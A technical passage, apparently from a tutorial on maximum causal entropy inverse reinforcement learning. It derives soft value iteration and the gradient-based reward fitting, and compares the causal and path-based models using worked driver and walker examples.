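A standard way to solve such a problem is to give each constraint a price, called a Lagrange multiplier, and add the priced violations to the objective. With one multiplier $\theta_i$ for each feature, this gives the Lagrangian

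$$\Lambda(\pi,\theta) = H(A \,\|\, S) + \theta \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big).$$

The demonstrator's term does not depend on $\pi$. For any fixed $\theta$, the best policy is therefore the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(\theta\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t) - \log \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

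This is the expected return for the reward $r(s,a) = \theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, plus the causal entropy. The multipliers therefore act as reward weights, although the original problem did not mention a reward. Gleave and Toyer say that the resemblance to ordinary planning makes this interpretation "(somewhat) justified". Whether the demonstrator pursues such a reward is a separate empirical question.

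The best policy is easiest to find from the end. In a state $s$ at the last step, the policy must maximise $\sum_a \pi(a)\,[r(s,a) - \log \pi(a)]$ with probabilities that add up to 1. Call the multiplier for that condition $\lambda$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(a)$ to zero gives

$$r(s,a) - \log \pi(a) - 1 - \lambda = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi(a) = \exp\big(r(s,a) - 1 - \lambda\big).$$

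The exponential appears because the derivative of entropy contains a logarithm. Choosing $\lambda$ so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the softmax of the rewards. Then $r(s,a) - \log \pi(a)$ equals $\log \sum_{a'} \exp r(s,a')$ for every action. This value, called the soft maximum, is the highest expected reward plus entropy achievable in the state.

One step earlier, the calculation is the same, except that the reward is replaced by the immediate reward plus the discounted expected soft value of the next state. Working backwards from $V^{\text{soft}}_T = 0$ reproduces the soft Q equations, with a separate $Q^{\text{soft}}_t$ and $V^{\text{soft}}_t$ for each step, and the policy is $\pi_t(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q^{\text{soft}}_t(s,a) - V^{\text{soft}}_t(s)\big)$. Gleave and Toyer reach the same result by differentiating the whole objective at once, which gives an exponent containing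 an expectation over all later rewards and action probabilities. Computing that expectation directly would require listing exponentially many trajectories, which the recursion avoids.

The second junction is worth $\log(1 + e^\theta)$ to the driver, who passes the market with probability $e^\theta/(2 + e^\theta)$. This probability is 1/4 when $\theta = \ln(2/3)$, or about −0.41. The observer infers a mild dislike of the market, because a driver with a weight of zero would pass it on a third of all trips. An observer who assumed the optimal-Q model would infer a weight of zero from the same record, because under that model a driver with zero weight chooses evenly at both junctions and passes the market on a quarter of trips.

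Finite weights exist only if some policy matches the features while giving every action a positive probability. If a walker took the safe path all ten times, no such policy exists, and the estimate of $w$ grows without bound. Ziebart and his co-authors suggest letting the constraints hold within a small margin in such cases.

### Is the problem convex?

Solving the problem through its multipliers is sure to work if the problem is convex. Convexity here means that mixing two permitted solutions gives another permitted solution, whose entropy is at least the average of theirs. The 2010 paper describes the problem as convex, and Heim's guide repeats this. Gleave and Toyer write that it is "not convex in general", but still use the method for convex problems.

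The disagreement comes from the choice of variables. The driver may turn left at the two junctions with probabilities 1 and 1/4, or with probabilities 1/4 and 1, since both policies pass the market on a quarter of trips. Averaging these turning probabilities gives 5/8 at each junction, a policy that passes the market on 39 per cent of trips and so violates the constraint. The problem is therefore not convex in the per-step probabilities that Gleave and Toyer use. Averaging the probabilities of complete trips instead keeps the market trip at 1/4 and gives the other two 3/8 each, which is the best permitted policy.

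The 2010 proof uses the second kind of variable, the product $P(A \,\|\, S)$ for each complete sequence. The feature constraints and the requirement that actions not depend on future states are both linear in these products. The entropy is concave because it is a sum of terms of the form $-p \log p$ with fixed positive weights. The paper's notation is confusing because it puts the per-step probabilities under the maximisation sign.

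There are too many complete sequences to compute with, but occupancy measures give the same convexity with far fewer variables. An occupancy measure $\rho(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Dividing it by its sum over all actions in $s$ recovers the policy. Optimising over policies is generally a nonconvex problem, but an equivalent problem over occupancy measures is convex, and entropy is strictly concave in them. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) calls this "hidden convexity".

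Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, make the same change of variables for large populations in which each individual responds to the crowd's behaviour. They state the entropy problem over policies, then solve a convex version over occupancy measures. The same reformulation justifies Gleave and Toyer's use of the convex recipe, because it rules out local maxima that are not global.

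### The guarantee on predictions

Maximum entropy may sound like a matter of taste, but it has a consequence for prediction. Log-loss is the usual penalty for a probabilistic forecast, $-\log$ of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. Ziebart and his co-authors proved that the maximum causal entropy policy minimises the worst-case log-loss. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present this as a game in which a predictor chooses a policy $q$ and an opponent chooses the demonstrator's real policy $p$. Without discounting, the predictor solves

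$$\min_{q}\;\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[-\sum_t \log q(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $p$ may be any policy that matches the known feature expectations.

The recursion gives a short proof. If $q$ is the maximum causal entropy policy, its loss at each step is $V^{\text{soft}}_t - Q^{\text{soft}}_t$. Expanding the soft Q and summing over the steps cancels the intermediate values on average, leaving the soft value of the starting state minus the expected return under $\theta$. Every permitted $p$ has the same expected features and therefore the same expected return. The opponent therefore can't influence the loss, which always equals the causal entropy of $q$. Any other predictor does worse when the demonstrator follows $q$, because the best forecast of a random process is its true distribution.

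In the driver example, the maximum entropy forecast has an average loss of 1.08 per trip under any policy that takes the driver to the market on one trip in four. Forecasting an even choice at each junction gives an average loss of 0.87 if the driver rarely turns left at the start but always does so at the second junction, and 1.39 if the driver always starts with a left. In work on games with several players, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey restate the guarantee for a gambler who uses the forecast to bet on the players' actions at uniform odds, which maximizes the worst-case growth rate of the gambler's money.

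The guarantee assumes that the observer has the correct transition probabilities and the demonstrator's true feature expectations. *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) describes the method as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. If the observer is wrong about the known process, for example about the odds of falling into the ditch, the proof no longer applies. Ten observations also give only a rough estimate of the feature expectations. The theorem covers predictions in the environment where the demonstrations took place, and it does not establish that $\theta$ is what the demonstrator wants or that a forecast based on $\theta$ will be accurate on a new map.

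The guarantee is not unique to this form of entropy. Mai and colleagues multiply the logarithm of the action probabilities in each state by a factor $\mu(s)$ and prove a guarantee of the same kind for the resulting weighted loss. The factor works like a separate temperature for each state. If three roads are equally good and two of them separate only near the end, then letting $\mu$ approach zero at the late split moves the prediction from a third for each road towards a half for the separate road and a quarter for each branch. The choice between the two predictions therefore depends on which errors the observer wants to penalise, which is an assumption of the minimax theorem.

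### Soft value iteration as an algorithm

For a given reward, a program computes the policy as follows:

1. Set $V(s)$ to zero for every state.
2. For every state and action, set $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)V(s')$.
3. For every state, set $V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$, and return to step 2.

Steps 2 and 3 make one sweep. With a horizon of $T$ steps, the program runs exactly $T$ sweeps and keeps the results of each, since the policy can change as the end approaches. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the finite-horizon problem has a unique solution whenever entropy has a positive weight. With an infinite horizon, the program repeats the sweeps until the values converge, and the same policy applies at every time step.

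Step 2 takes most of the computation. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions in each, it needs about $|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|$ multiplications if any action can lead to any state. If each action has at most $b$ possible next states, this drops to $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|b$. Step 3 adds $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ exponentials, which ordinary value iteration doesn't need. On the Pittsburgh road network, each of the 900,000 moves leads to one known segment, so a sweep needs about 900,000 look-ups. A full table of transition probabilities would have 270 billion entries. Even so, Ziebart and colleagues saved time in 2008 by considering only a fixed class of reasonably good routes for each trip.

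When $\gamma$ is below 1, soft value iteration converges to a unique solution from any starting point. Adding $c$ to every soft Q in a state raises the soft maximum by exactly $c$, and raising any single soft Q never lowers the soft maximum. So if two sets of soft Q values differ by at most $c$, their soft maxima also differ by at most $c$. Step 2 then multiplies this difference by $\gamma$. Each sweep is therefore a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes at most 66 sweeps when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 688 when it is 0.99.

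*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) describes a variant called soft policy iteration. The program holds the policy fixed while it computes that policy's soft Q, then updates the policy. The soft Q computation is also a contraction, and this variant too converges to the best policy.

Without discounting, an infinite horizon can cause trouble even if every step costs something. Imagine a walker in a square who can leave at no cost or walk another lap, clockwise or anticlockwise, at a cost of $c$. The soft value of the square satisfies

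$$e^{V} = 1 + 2e^{-c}\,e^{V}.$$

If a lap has a reward of −1, the solution is $V = 1.33$. If the reward is −0.5, there is no solution, and the computed value keeps growing with every sweep because the choice of direction adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, per lap, more than the 0.5 that the lap subtracts. Ziebart and his co-authors noted this kind of failure in 2008 and added that the weights that best fit finite-length demonstrations avoid it.

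Alkır and colleagues face a related difficulty because they maximise the average reward per step, with no discount to shrink the errors. They assume that the next-state distributions for all states and actions have at least a fixed amount of probability in common. Subtracting this common part leaves transition probabilities that sum to less than 1, which shrinks the errors as a discount would.

When actions are continuous, an integral replaces the sum in step 3. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey found a closed form for linear dynamics with Gaussian noise and a quadratic reward, where the soft value stays quadratic. They tested it on a simulated helicopter, using five deliberately noisy attempts at hovering as demonstrations. The optimal controller for the learned cost did at least as well as the demonstrations when measured by the original cost. An earlier method, maximum margin planning, did badly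 because no cost function made the noisy attempts optimal.

The shortcut example needs only one sweep. With soft Q values of 1 and $(1-w)/2$, the fork itself is worth $\log\big(e + e^{(1-w)/2}\big)$, and

$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(1+w)/2\big)}.$$

When $w$ is 3, the fork is worth 1.13, slightly more than the goal. As the ditch gets worse, the probability of "safe" approaches 1.

### Maximum entropy over paths

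The 2008 version of the method, maximum entropy IRL, works with probabilities of whole paths. When the transitions are deterministic, it makes the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its return. For environments with chance, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied this by the transition probabilities along the path $\tau$:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\big(R(\tau)\big)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

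where $R(\tau)$ is the path's return.

The walker has three possible paths. The safe one has weight $e$, the lucky shortcut $e/2$, and the unlucky one $e^{-w}/2$. Therefore

$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{e}{e + e/2 + e^{-w}/2} = \frac{2}{3 + e^{-(1+w)}}.$$

This never exceeds 2/3, however bad the ditch is, because a worse ditch reduces the weight of the unlucky path but not that of the lucky one. The causal model averages the two outcomes before taking the exponential, so a worse ditch keeps lowering the value of the shortcut.

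In effect, the path model treats luck as something the walker can choose. When $w$ is 3, it implies that 98 per cent of shortcuts reach the goal, although the observer knows that only half do. Ziebart and colleagues later described this as an agent "paying" a penalty, the logarithm of the outcome's probability, to ignore the environment's real randomness. Here, a walker who could guarantee success for a penalty of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, would have little reason to fear the ditch.

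The path formula was meant to approximate a model in which chance settles the outcome of every action in advance, so that the demonstrator faces a deterministic problem. That model is generally intractable, so the 2008 paper assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. For the walker, the exact model is easy to compute, but it is wrong because it lets the walker know in advance whether the shortcut will succeed. Half the time it will, and the walker takes either path with equal probability. The other half of the time, the walker knows the shortcut leads into the ditch and avoids it. The probability of "safe" is therefore at most 3/4.

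| Ditch penalty $w$ | Causal model | Outcomes settled in advance | Path formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 59% |
| 3 | 88% | 74% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 75% | 67% |

The errors are small when the ditch is harmless and grow as it becomes more dangerous. They also distort the inferred reward. If a walker takes the safe path 66 per cent of the time, the causal model gives a $w$ of 0.3 and the path formula gives 2.5. If the walker takes it 90 per cent of the time, the path formula has no finite estimate, because making the ditch worse always improves the fit slightly.

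In Gleave and Toyer's RiskyPath, the path model can even give the risky route, whose expected return is about −50, a higher probability than the safe one. This happens when the discount factor is low enough for the second step to sufficiently reduce the safe route's return. If rewards arrive on entering a state, the discount factor must be below about 0.31.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, acknowledged that their earlier treatment of chance was approximate and proposed an exact one. They maximised the entropy of paths relative to the distribution that the environment's randomness would produce. Maximising this relative entropy over all conceivable path distributions gives the 2008 formula again, so the maximisation must also exclude distributions in which the shortcut succeeds more often than it really does. For the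 distributions that remain, relative entropy and causal entropy differ only by a constant. The recursion they published averages over next states, as the soft Q does, though the printed version is missing a logarithm.

When transitions are deterministic, the two methods agree. Without discounting, the log-probability of a path under the causal model is the sum over its steps of

$$Q^{\text{soft}}_t - V^{\text{soft}}_t = r_t + V^{\text{soft}}_{t+1} - V^{\text{soft}}_t.$$

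When transitions are deterministic, the intermediate soft values cancel in the log-probability of a path, leaving the return minus the soft value of the starting state. The probability of a path is therefore proportional to the exponential of its return. Random transitions prevent this cancellation because the average value of the possible next states differs from the value of the one that follows. The Pittsburgh road network is deterministic, so the taxi results cannot show that either method is better.

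Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models in a simulated pursuit game that involved chance. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, each wanting to meet or avoid the others, and an agent's attempted moves succeeded with a fixed probability between 0.2 and 1. Both models learned from five sequences of 40 steps and predicted the actions in another. The causal model consistently predicted better across six versions of the game. The agents followed optimal policies for randomly drawn planning horizons, so neither model described them exactly.

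## Fitting the reward by gradient ascent

Soft value iteration predicts behaviour from a given reward, but an observer has to infer the reward from behaviour. MCE IRL therefore runs soft value iteration many times, adjusting the reward weights $\theta$ after each run until the model's feature expectations match the demonstrator's.

Economists fit dynamic discrete choice models with the same loop. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the nested fixed point algorithm, which Rust published in 1988. Its outer loop adjusts the parameters to increase the likelihood, and its inner loop solves the soft Q equations again for each new set of parameters. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) shows that this algorithm and MCE IRL are equivalent when the likelihood is an expectation over the demonstrator's distribution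 of trajectories. The two can give different results when fitted to a finite record of trajectories.

### One round of the loop

Each round has three stages:

1. Backward: run soft value iteration for the reward $\theta\cdot\phi$ to get the policy $\pi_t(a \mid s)$.
2. Forward: compute the probability $D_t(s)$ that this policy is in state $s$ at step $t$. $D_0(s)$ is the known chance of starting in $s$, and after that

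$$D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\,\pi_t(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a).$$

3. Update: add up the features over these visits to get the model's feature expectations, $\mu(\pi_\theta) = \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\,\pi_t(a\mid s)\,\phi(s,a)$, and move the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(\mu_{\mathcal{D}} - \mu(\pi_\theta)\big),$$

where $\mu_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the demonstrator's average and $\alpha$ is the step size. If the demonstrator collects more of a feature than the model predicts, its weight goes up.

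For the driver who passes the market on one trip in four, we start with a market weight of zero. In the backward pass, the second junction has value $\ln 2$, so the model's driver turns left with probability 2/3 at the first junction and 1/2 at the second. In the forward pass, 2/3 of trips reach the second junction and 1/3 pass the market. The observed frequency minus the model's is 1/4 − 1/3, or −0.083, so a step size of 1 lowers the weight to −0.083. Further rounds lower it to the exact solution, about −0.41.

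For journeys that end at a known place, such as a port, Heim starts the backward pass with a soft value of minus infinity everywhere except the port. After $k$ sweeps, only places within $k$ moves of the port have finite values, and routes that never reach the port contribute nothing to those values. The forward pass then repeats until the visit frequencies stop changing. The analyst must therefore choose three stopping rules, one for each pass and one for the whole loop.

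Both passes have to run again after every change in the weights, which takes most of the computing time. According to Rawat and Rust, economists typically solve the inner problem with Newton's method, which needs only a few iterations but takes on the order of $|\mathcal{S}|^3$ operations for each. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, one Newton iteration takes roughly as much computation as 100 sweeps of soft value iteration, so Newton's method is faster mainly when the discount factor is close to 1. For problems too large for either approach, researchers estimate the expectations from samples.

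### Deriving the gradient

The update rule in stage 3 comes from the log-likelihood of the demonstrations. Leaving out discounting for the moment, and writing $Q$ and $V$ for the soft values, the log-likelihood of one trajectory is

$$\log L(\theta) = \sum_t \big[Q_t(s_t,a_t) - V_t(s_t)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

The constant contains the transition probabilities, which do not depend on the reward. Differentiating the soft maximum gives a weighted average in which the weights are the policy's own probabilities:

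$$\nabla V_t(s) = \frac{\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)}\,\nabla Q_t(s,a)}{\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)}} = \sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s)\,\nabla Q_t(s,a).$$

Differentiating the soft Q gives

$$\nabla Q_t(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\nabla V_{t+1}(s').$$

Together, these equations make $\nabla Q_t(s,a)$ the expected total of each feature from step $t$ onwards, for someone who takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the model's policy afterwards. Call this $F_t(s,a)$. The gradient is then

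$$\nabla \log L(\theta) = \sum_t \Big[F_t(s_t,a_t) - \sum_a \pi_t(a\mid s_t)\,F_t(s_t,a)\Big].$$

At each decision, it compares what the chosen action leads to with what the model's average action leads to.

Most of the terms have to cancel to get from here to the update rule. $F_t(s_t,a_t)$ contains the average of $\nabla V_{t+1}$ over the states that might have come next, and the term for the next time step subtracts $\nabla V_{t+1}$ for the state that did. If the two are equal, they cancel and leave the trajectory's feature total minus $\nabla V_0(s_0)$, which is the model's feature expectation from the starting state. They are always equal when transitions are deterministic, but only equal on average when transitions involve chance. Gleave and Toyer point out that the cancellation fails for a finite sample, but call it a reasonable approximation for a large one.

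With discounting, Gleave and Toyer multiply the log-probability of the action at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so later actions count for less. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, the action at step 10 has about a third of the weight of the action at step 0. The result is not the logarithm of a true probability, but its gradient matches the discounted feature expectations. An ordinary likelihood weights every action equally. Given unlimited data from a demonstrator who follows the model, both versions give the same reward, but they may give different rewards if the demonstrator departs from the model.

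### Fitting the ditch

In the shortcut example, the only unknown is $w$, and the only feature with an unknown weight is a visit to the ditch. The log-likelihood of nine safe choices and one shortcut is $9\log P(\text{safe}) + \log P(\text{shortcut})$, and its derivative is

$$\frac{d \log L}{dw} = \frac{9 - 10\,P(\text{safe})}{2}.$$

The 2 appears because only half of all shortcuts reach the ditch. At $w = 0$ the model's walker takes the safe path 62 per cent of the time, so its expected number of ditch visits in ten trips is 1.89. The single recorded shortcut counts as 0.5 expected visits. The difference is 1.39, so with a step size of 1 the first update raises $w$ from 0 to 1.39.

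| Round | $w$ | Chance of "safe" | Expected ditch visits in ten trips | Next change in $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 62% | 1.89 | +1.39 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 77% | 1.16 | +0.66 |
| 2 | 2.05 | 82% | 0.89 | +0.39 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 85% | 0.76 | +0.26 |
| 4 | 2.70 | 86% | 0.68 | +0.18 |
| Limit | 3.39 | 90% | 0.50 | 0 |

The weight $w$ converges to $2\ln 9 - 1$, or about 3.39, where the model's walker takes the safe path nine times in ten. Near the end, each round removes a little over a fifth of the remaining error, and $w$ gets within 0.01 of its final value after about 20 rounds.

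A step size that is too large can prevent convergence. With a step size of 10, the first update overshoots to 13.9, and the program ends up jumping between about 2.4 and 5.2 forever. Averaging the gradient over the ten records instead of summing it makes every step ten times smaller, so a step size that suits one convention may be useless under the other. Heim divides the learning rate by a counter that grows by one each round, with 1,000 as a possible starting value, so the steps shrink over time.

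### Ten safe choices out of ten

If the walker takes the safe path every time, the derivative becomes $5\,(1 - P(\text{safe}))$. This is positive for every finite $w$, so a larger ditch penalty always makes the record more probable. Ten safe choices have a probability of 35 per cent at $w = 3.39$ and 96 per cent at $w = 10$. The probability keeps rising towards 100 per cent but doesn't reach it at any finite $w$, so the likelihood has no maximum.

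A program running on this record can appear to converge because its steps get smaller as $P(\text{safe})$ approaches 1. With a step size of 1, however, $w$ grows from about 10 after 100 rounds to about 15 after 1,000, so the reported estimate depends on when the program stopped.

The usual remedy is to regularise by subtracting a penalty for large weights from the log-likelihood. The table shows the estimates of $w$ with a penalty of $\lambda w^2/2$.

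| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Nine safe, one shortcut | Ten safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | no finite estimate |
| 0.01 | 3.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The penalty makes the estimate finite, but for the all-safe record it also largely determines the estimate's value. It pulls $w$ towards 0, where the ditch has a reward of zero, and the analyst chooses that reference point. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is the logarithm of a normal prior centred on zero, and the estimate is the peak of the posterior.

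Ziebart and colleagues justify regularisation on the grounds that the demonstrator's feature averages come from small samples and are uncertain, so there is no reason to match them exactly. If the model's ditch visits may differ from the observed number by up to $\epsilon$, the corresponding penalty is $\epsilon|w|$. For the all-safe record, a margin of 0.1 visits in ten trips lets the walker take the shortcut 2 per cent of the time, which gives a $w$ of 6.8. This margin is easier to interpret than $\lambda$ because it is measured in ditch visits.

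### How luck affects the estimate

So far, the one shortcut has counted as half a visit to the ditch. An observer who instead records what happened will count either one visit or none, so the estimate depends on the walker's luck.

| What followed the shortcut | Maximum likelihood | Matching raw ditch counts |
|---|---|---|
| The ditch | 3.39 | 1.77 |
| The goal | 3.39 | no finite estimate |

The likelihood depends only on the walker's choices, because the probability of landing in the ditch after taking the shortcut does not depend on $w$. Matching the raw count of falls instead makes an unlucky walker seem to mind the ditch less. To match one recorded fall, the fitted walker must take the safe path 80 per cent of the time, so $w$ is only $2\ln 4 - 1$. If no falls are recorded, the fit is the same as for ten safe choices.

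Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact formula for the discrepancy. For a single trajectory without discounting,

$$-\sum_t\log \pi_t(a_t\mid s_t) = \Big[V_0 - \sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \sum_t \Big[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\,V_{t+1}\Big],$$

where $V_0$ is the expected soft value at the start and the last expectation is over the possible next states. The left-hand side is what maximum likelihood minimises. Feature matching minimises only the first bracket on the right. The remaining sum measures luck, the value of where the demonstrator ended up minus the value to be expected beforehand. (If the starting state is also random, the sum includes a term for that.) For the walker, treating the ditch and the goal as next states, luck is $-(1+w)/2$ after a fall and $+(1+w)/2$ after a lucky shortcut.

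When transitions are deterministic, luck is zero and the two methods agree on any record. When transitions are random, luck averages out only as records accumulate. If the walker takes ten shortcuts in 100 trips and seven of them end in the ditch, matching raw counts gives a $w$ of 2.6. If only three do, it gives 4.5. Maximum likelihood gives 3.39 in both cases.

Counting the shortcut as half a visit removes the effect of chance, and both methods give 3.39. In longer problems, the exact likelihood gradient removes this effect at every decision, because $F_t$ is an average over the known transitions. The update rule in stage 3 leaves it in if the analyst uses raw feature totals for $\mu_{\mathcal{D}}$.

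The difference can matter in practice. In *Exact Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control for Modeling Human Attention Switching*, Schmitt, Bieg and colleagues (2016) modelled drivers dividing their attention between controlling the car and a second task. They fitted the reward both ways and also fitted a policy directly, without a reward. Both reward-based methods predicted better than the direct fit, especially when the control process changed. The two performed similarly on a large simulated data set but differed significantly on small sets and on data from real drivers. Schmitt and colleagues note that earlier work had not expected such a difference.

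Another practical advantage of maximum likelihood is that it can estimate the transition probabilities together with the reward, whereas feature matching has to take them as given. Rawat and Rust write the full likelihood as a product of choice probabilities and transition probabilities, with parameters in both.

### Convexity in the weights

The case for feature matching is that it is easier to optimise. It minimises

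$$g(\theta) = \max_\pi\big[H(A\,\|\,S) + \theta\cdot\mu(\pi)\big] - \theta\cdot\mu_{\mathcal{D}}.$$

For any fixed policy, the expression in brackets is a straight line in $\theta$ (or a plane, with several weights). The maximum of a collection of straight lines is convex, and subtracting another straight line keeps it convex, so every local minimum of $g$ is a global minimum. This holds whether or not the transitions are random, and whether or not the original problem is convex in the policy.

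With deterministic transitions the log-likelihood equals $-g$, so it has no false peaks either. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that random transitions can destroy this property, using an example with two steps and two states, $x$ and $y$. The demonstrator starts in $x$, where action $a$ leads to $y$ and action $b$ leads to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. Neither action earns a reward at this step. At the second step, action $a$ earns $\theta_x$ in state $x$ or $\theta_y$ in state $y$, and action $b$ earns nothing. In the only record, the demonstrator chooses $b$, happens to arrive in $y$, and then chooses $a$.

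| $\theta_x$ | $\theta_y$ | Probability of the recorded choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 27% |
| −1 | 3 | 19% |
| −4 | 2 | 23% |

The middle row is halfway between the other two, yet it fits worse than either. The likelihood is high when $x$ is attractive, because that explains the gamble on $b$. It is also fairly high when both states are worth little more than the randomness they allow, because the first choice then hardly matters. A log-likelihood can have such a dip without having false peaks. This one has no false peaks, because raising $\theta_x$ always makes the record more probable, so gradient ascent would not get stuck. But the usual guarantee no longer applies, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider it unclear whether maximum likelihood is computationally tractable when transitions involve chance.

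The walker's likelihood doesn't have this problem. The walker makes only one choice, so the Q-values are linear in $w$ and the log-likelihood is concave, whatever happens after the shortcut.

### How fast the error shrinks

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that when feature matching uses $n$ independent trajectories, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, so halving the error itself takes four times as many trajectories. The excess log-loss of the predictions, compared with the best weights available, also falls in proportion to $1/n$. Earlier guarantees for the excess loss fell only as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

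The result assumes a finite horizon, known transitions, and a reward that is linear in a fixed list of bounded features. The weights must lie within a known bound, and $n$ must exceed a threshold that depends on the problem. Every change in the weights must also alter the predicted behaviour. If some change does not, the gradient in that direction is always zero, so gradient ascent never moves the weights in that direction.

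The demonstrations do not have to cover every state, and the demonstrator does not have to follow the model. If the demonstrator departs from the model, the estimate converges to the best-fitting weights as data is added, but those weights may not describe what the demonstrator wants, and more data will not correct that error.

The theorem measures errors relative to the curvature of $g$, so an error that barely affects behaviour gets little weight. For the walker, the curvature per record is $P(\text{safe})\,P(\text{shortcut})/4$. If the true $w$ is 3.39, a maximum-likelihood estimate from 1,000 choices is typically off by about 0.2. If the true $w$ is 12.8, the walker takes the shortcut once in 1,000 trips, and the typical error from 1,000 choices is about 2. The squared error falls as $1/n$ in both cases, but for the same $n$ it is 90 times larger for the worse ditch.

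When transitions are deterministic and the demonstrator follows the model, no method can improve on the rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors. When transitions are random, feature matching may do worse than that limit because the randomness adds noise to the feature counts. For a walker who takes the safe path nine times in ten, matching raw ditch counts needs about 2.1 times as many records as maximum likelihood to reach the same precision. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that maximum likelihood could close this gap in general, but its lack of convexity is an obstacle. They leave open whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and computationally efficient when transitions are random.

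### The helicopter experiment

The 2010 helicopter experiment tested whether a fitted reward is good enough to control a machine. Ziebart and colleagues produced five demonstrations, each 100 time steps long, by adding noise to the actions of a controller that was optimal for hovering under a known quadratic cost.

The features were squares and products of the helicopter's state variables, so a policy that matches the demonstrations' expected feature values performs as well as the demonstrations under any quadratic cost on those variables, including the original cost. The optimal controller for the learned cost performed better than the demonstrations.

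The improvement over the demonstrations follows from the problem's quadratic form. Here the soft value differs from the ordinary optimal value only by a constant, so the model's actions scatter evenly around the optimal ones. Removing that scatter makes the helicopter deviate less from its target, which lowers any quadratic cost that penalises deviations. Ziebart and his co-authors conclude that the optimal controller for the learned cost is always at least as good as the demonstrations.

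The experiment favoured the method because the demonstrator's errors were random noise around optimal behaviour, much as the model assumes, and the true cost belonged to the family that the program searched. A pilot who consistently reacted too late would have been a harder test. The experiment also measured the controller's performance, which can be good even if the learned weights differ from the original ones.

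### Nonlinear rewards

A list of hand-picked features may not capture what the demonstrator cares about. The reward can instead be any differentiable function $r_\theta(s,a)$, such as a neural network. The derivation of the gradient goes through as before, with $\nabla r_\theta$ in place of the features:

$$\nabla \log L = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

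The same caveat about finite samples and chance applies. A program can keep the backward and forward passes unchanged, and only the last stage needs the network's derivatives.

The maximum entropy argument no longer applies when the reward is a neural network. With linear rewards, the weights are the multipliers for a fixed set of constraints, one for each feature. With a neural network, the quantities to match are the derivatives of the reward with respect to $\theta$, which change whenever $\theta$ does. There is then no fixed set of constraints under which the entropy is maximal, so the minimax guarantee on predictions does not carry over. Gleave and Toyer therefore justify the nonlinear version by maximum likelihood alone, and add that it appears to work well in practice.

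Convexity can also be lost when transitions are deterministic, for example if an analyst writes the ditch's penalty as $w = u^2$ to keep it from becoming negative. The derivative with respect to $u$ is $2u$ times the derivative with respect to $w$. The gradient is therefore zero at $u = 0$, and a program that starts there never moves, although $w = 0$ is far from the best fit.

Guarantees for general rewards are therefore weaker. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2022) shows that, after $K$ steps of an algorithm for maximising the likelihood, the expected squared length of the gradient is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$. A short gradient shows that the algorithm has nearly stopped improving, but it may have stopped at a point like $u = 0$. For linear rewards, the paper also proves that the fitted policy comes close to the demonstrator's.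 *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, 2022) shows that, with a linear reward, the maximum-likelihood solution corresponds to that of maximum entropy IRL.

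## Versions for large problems

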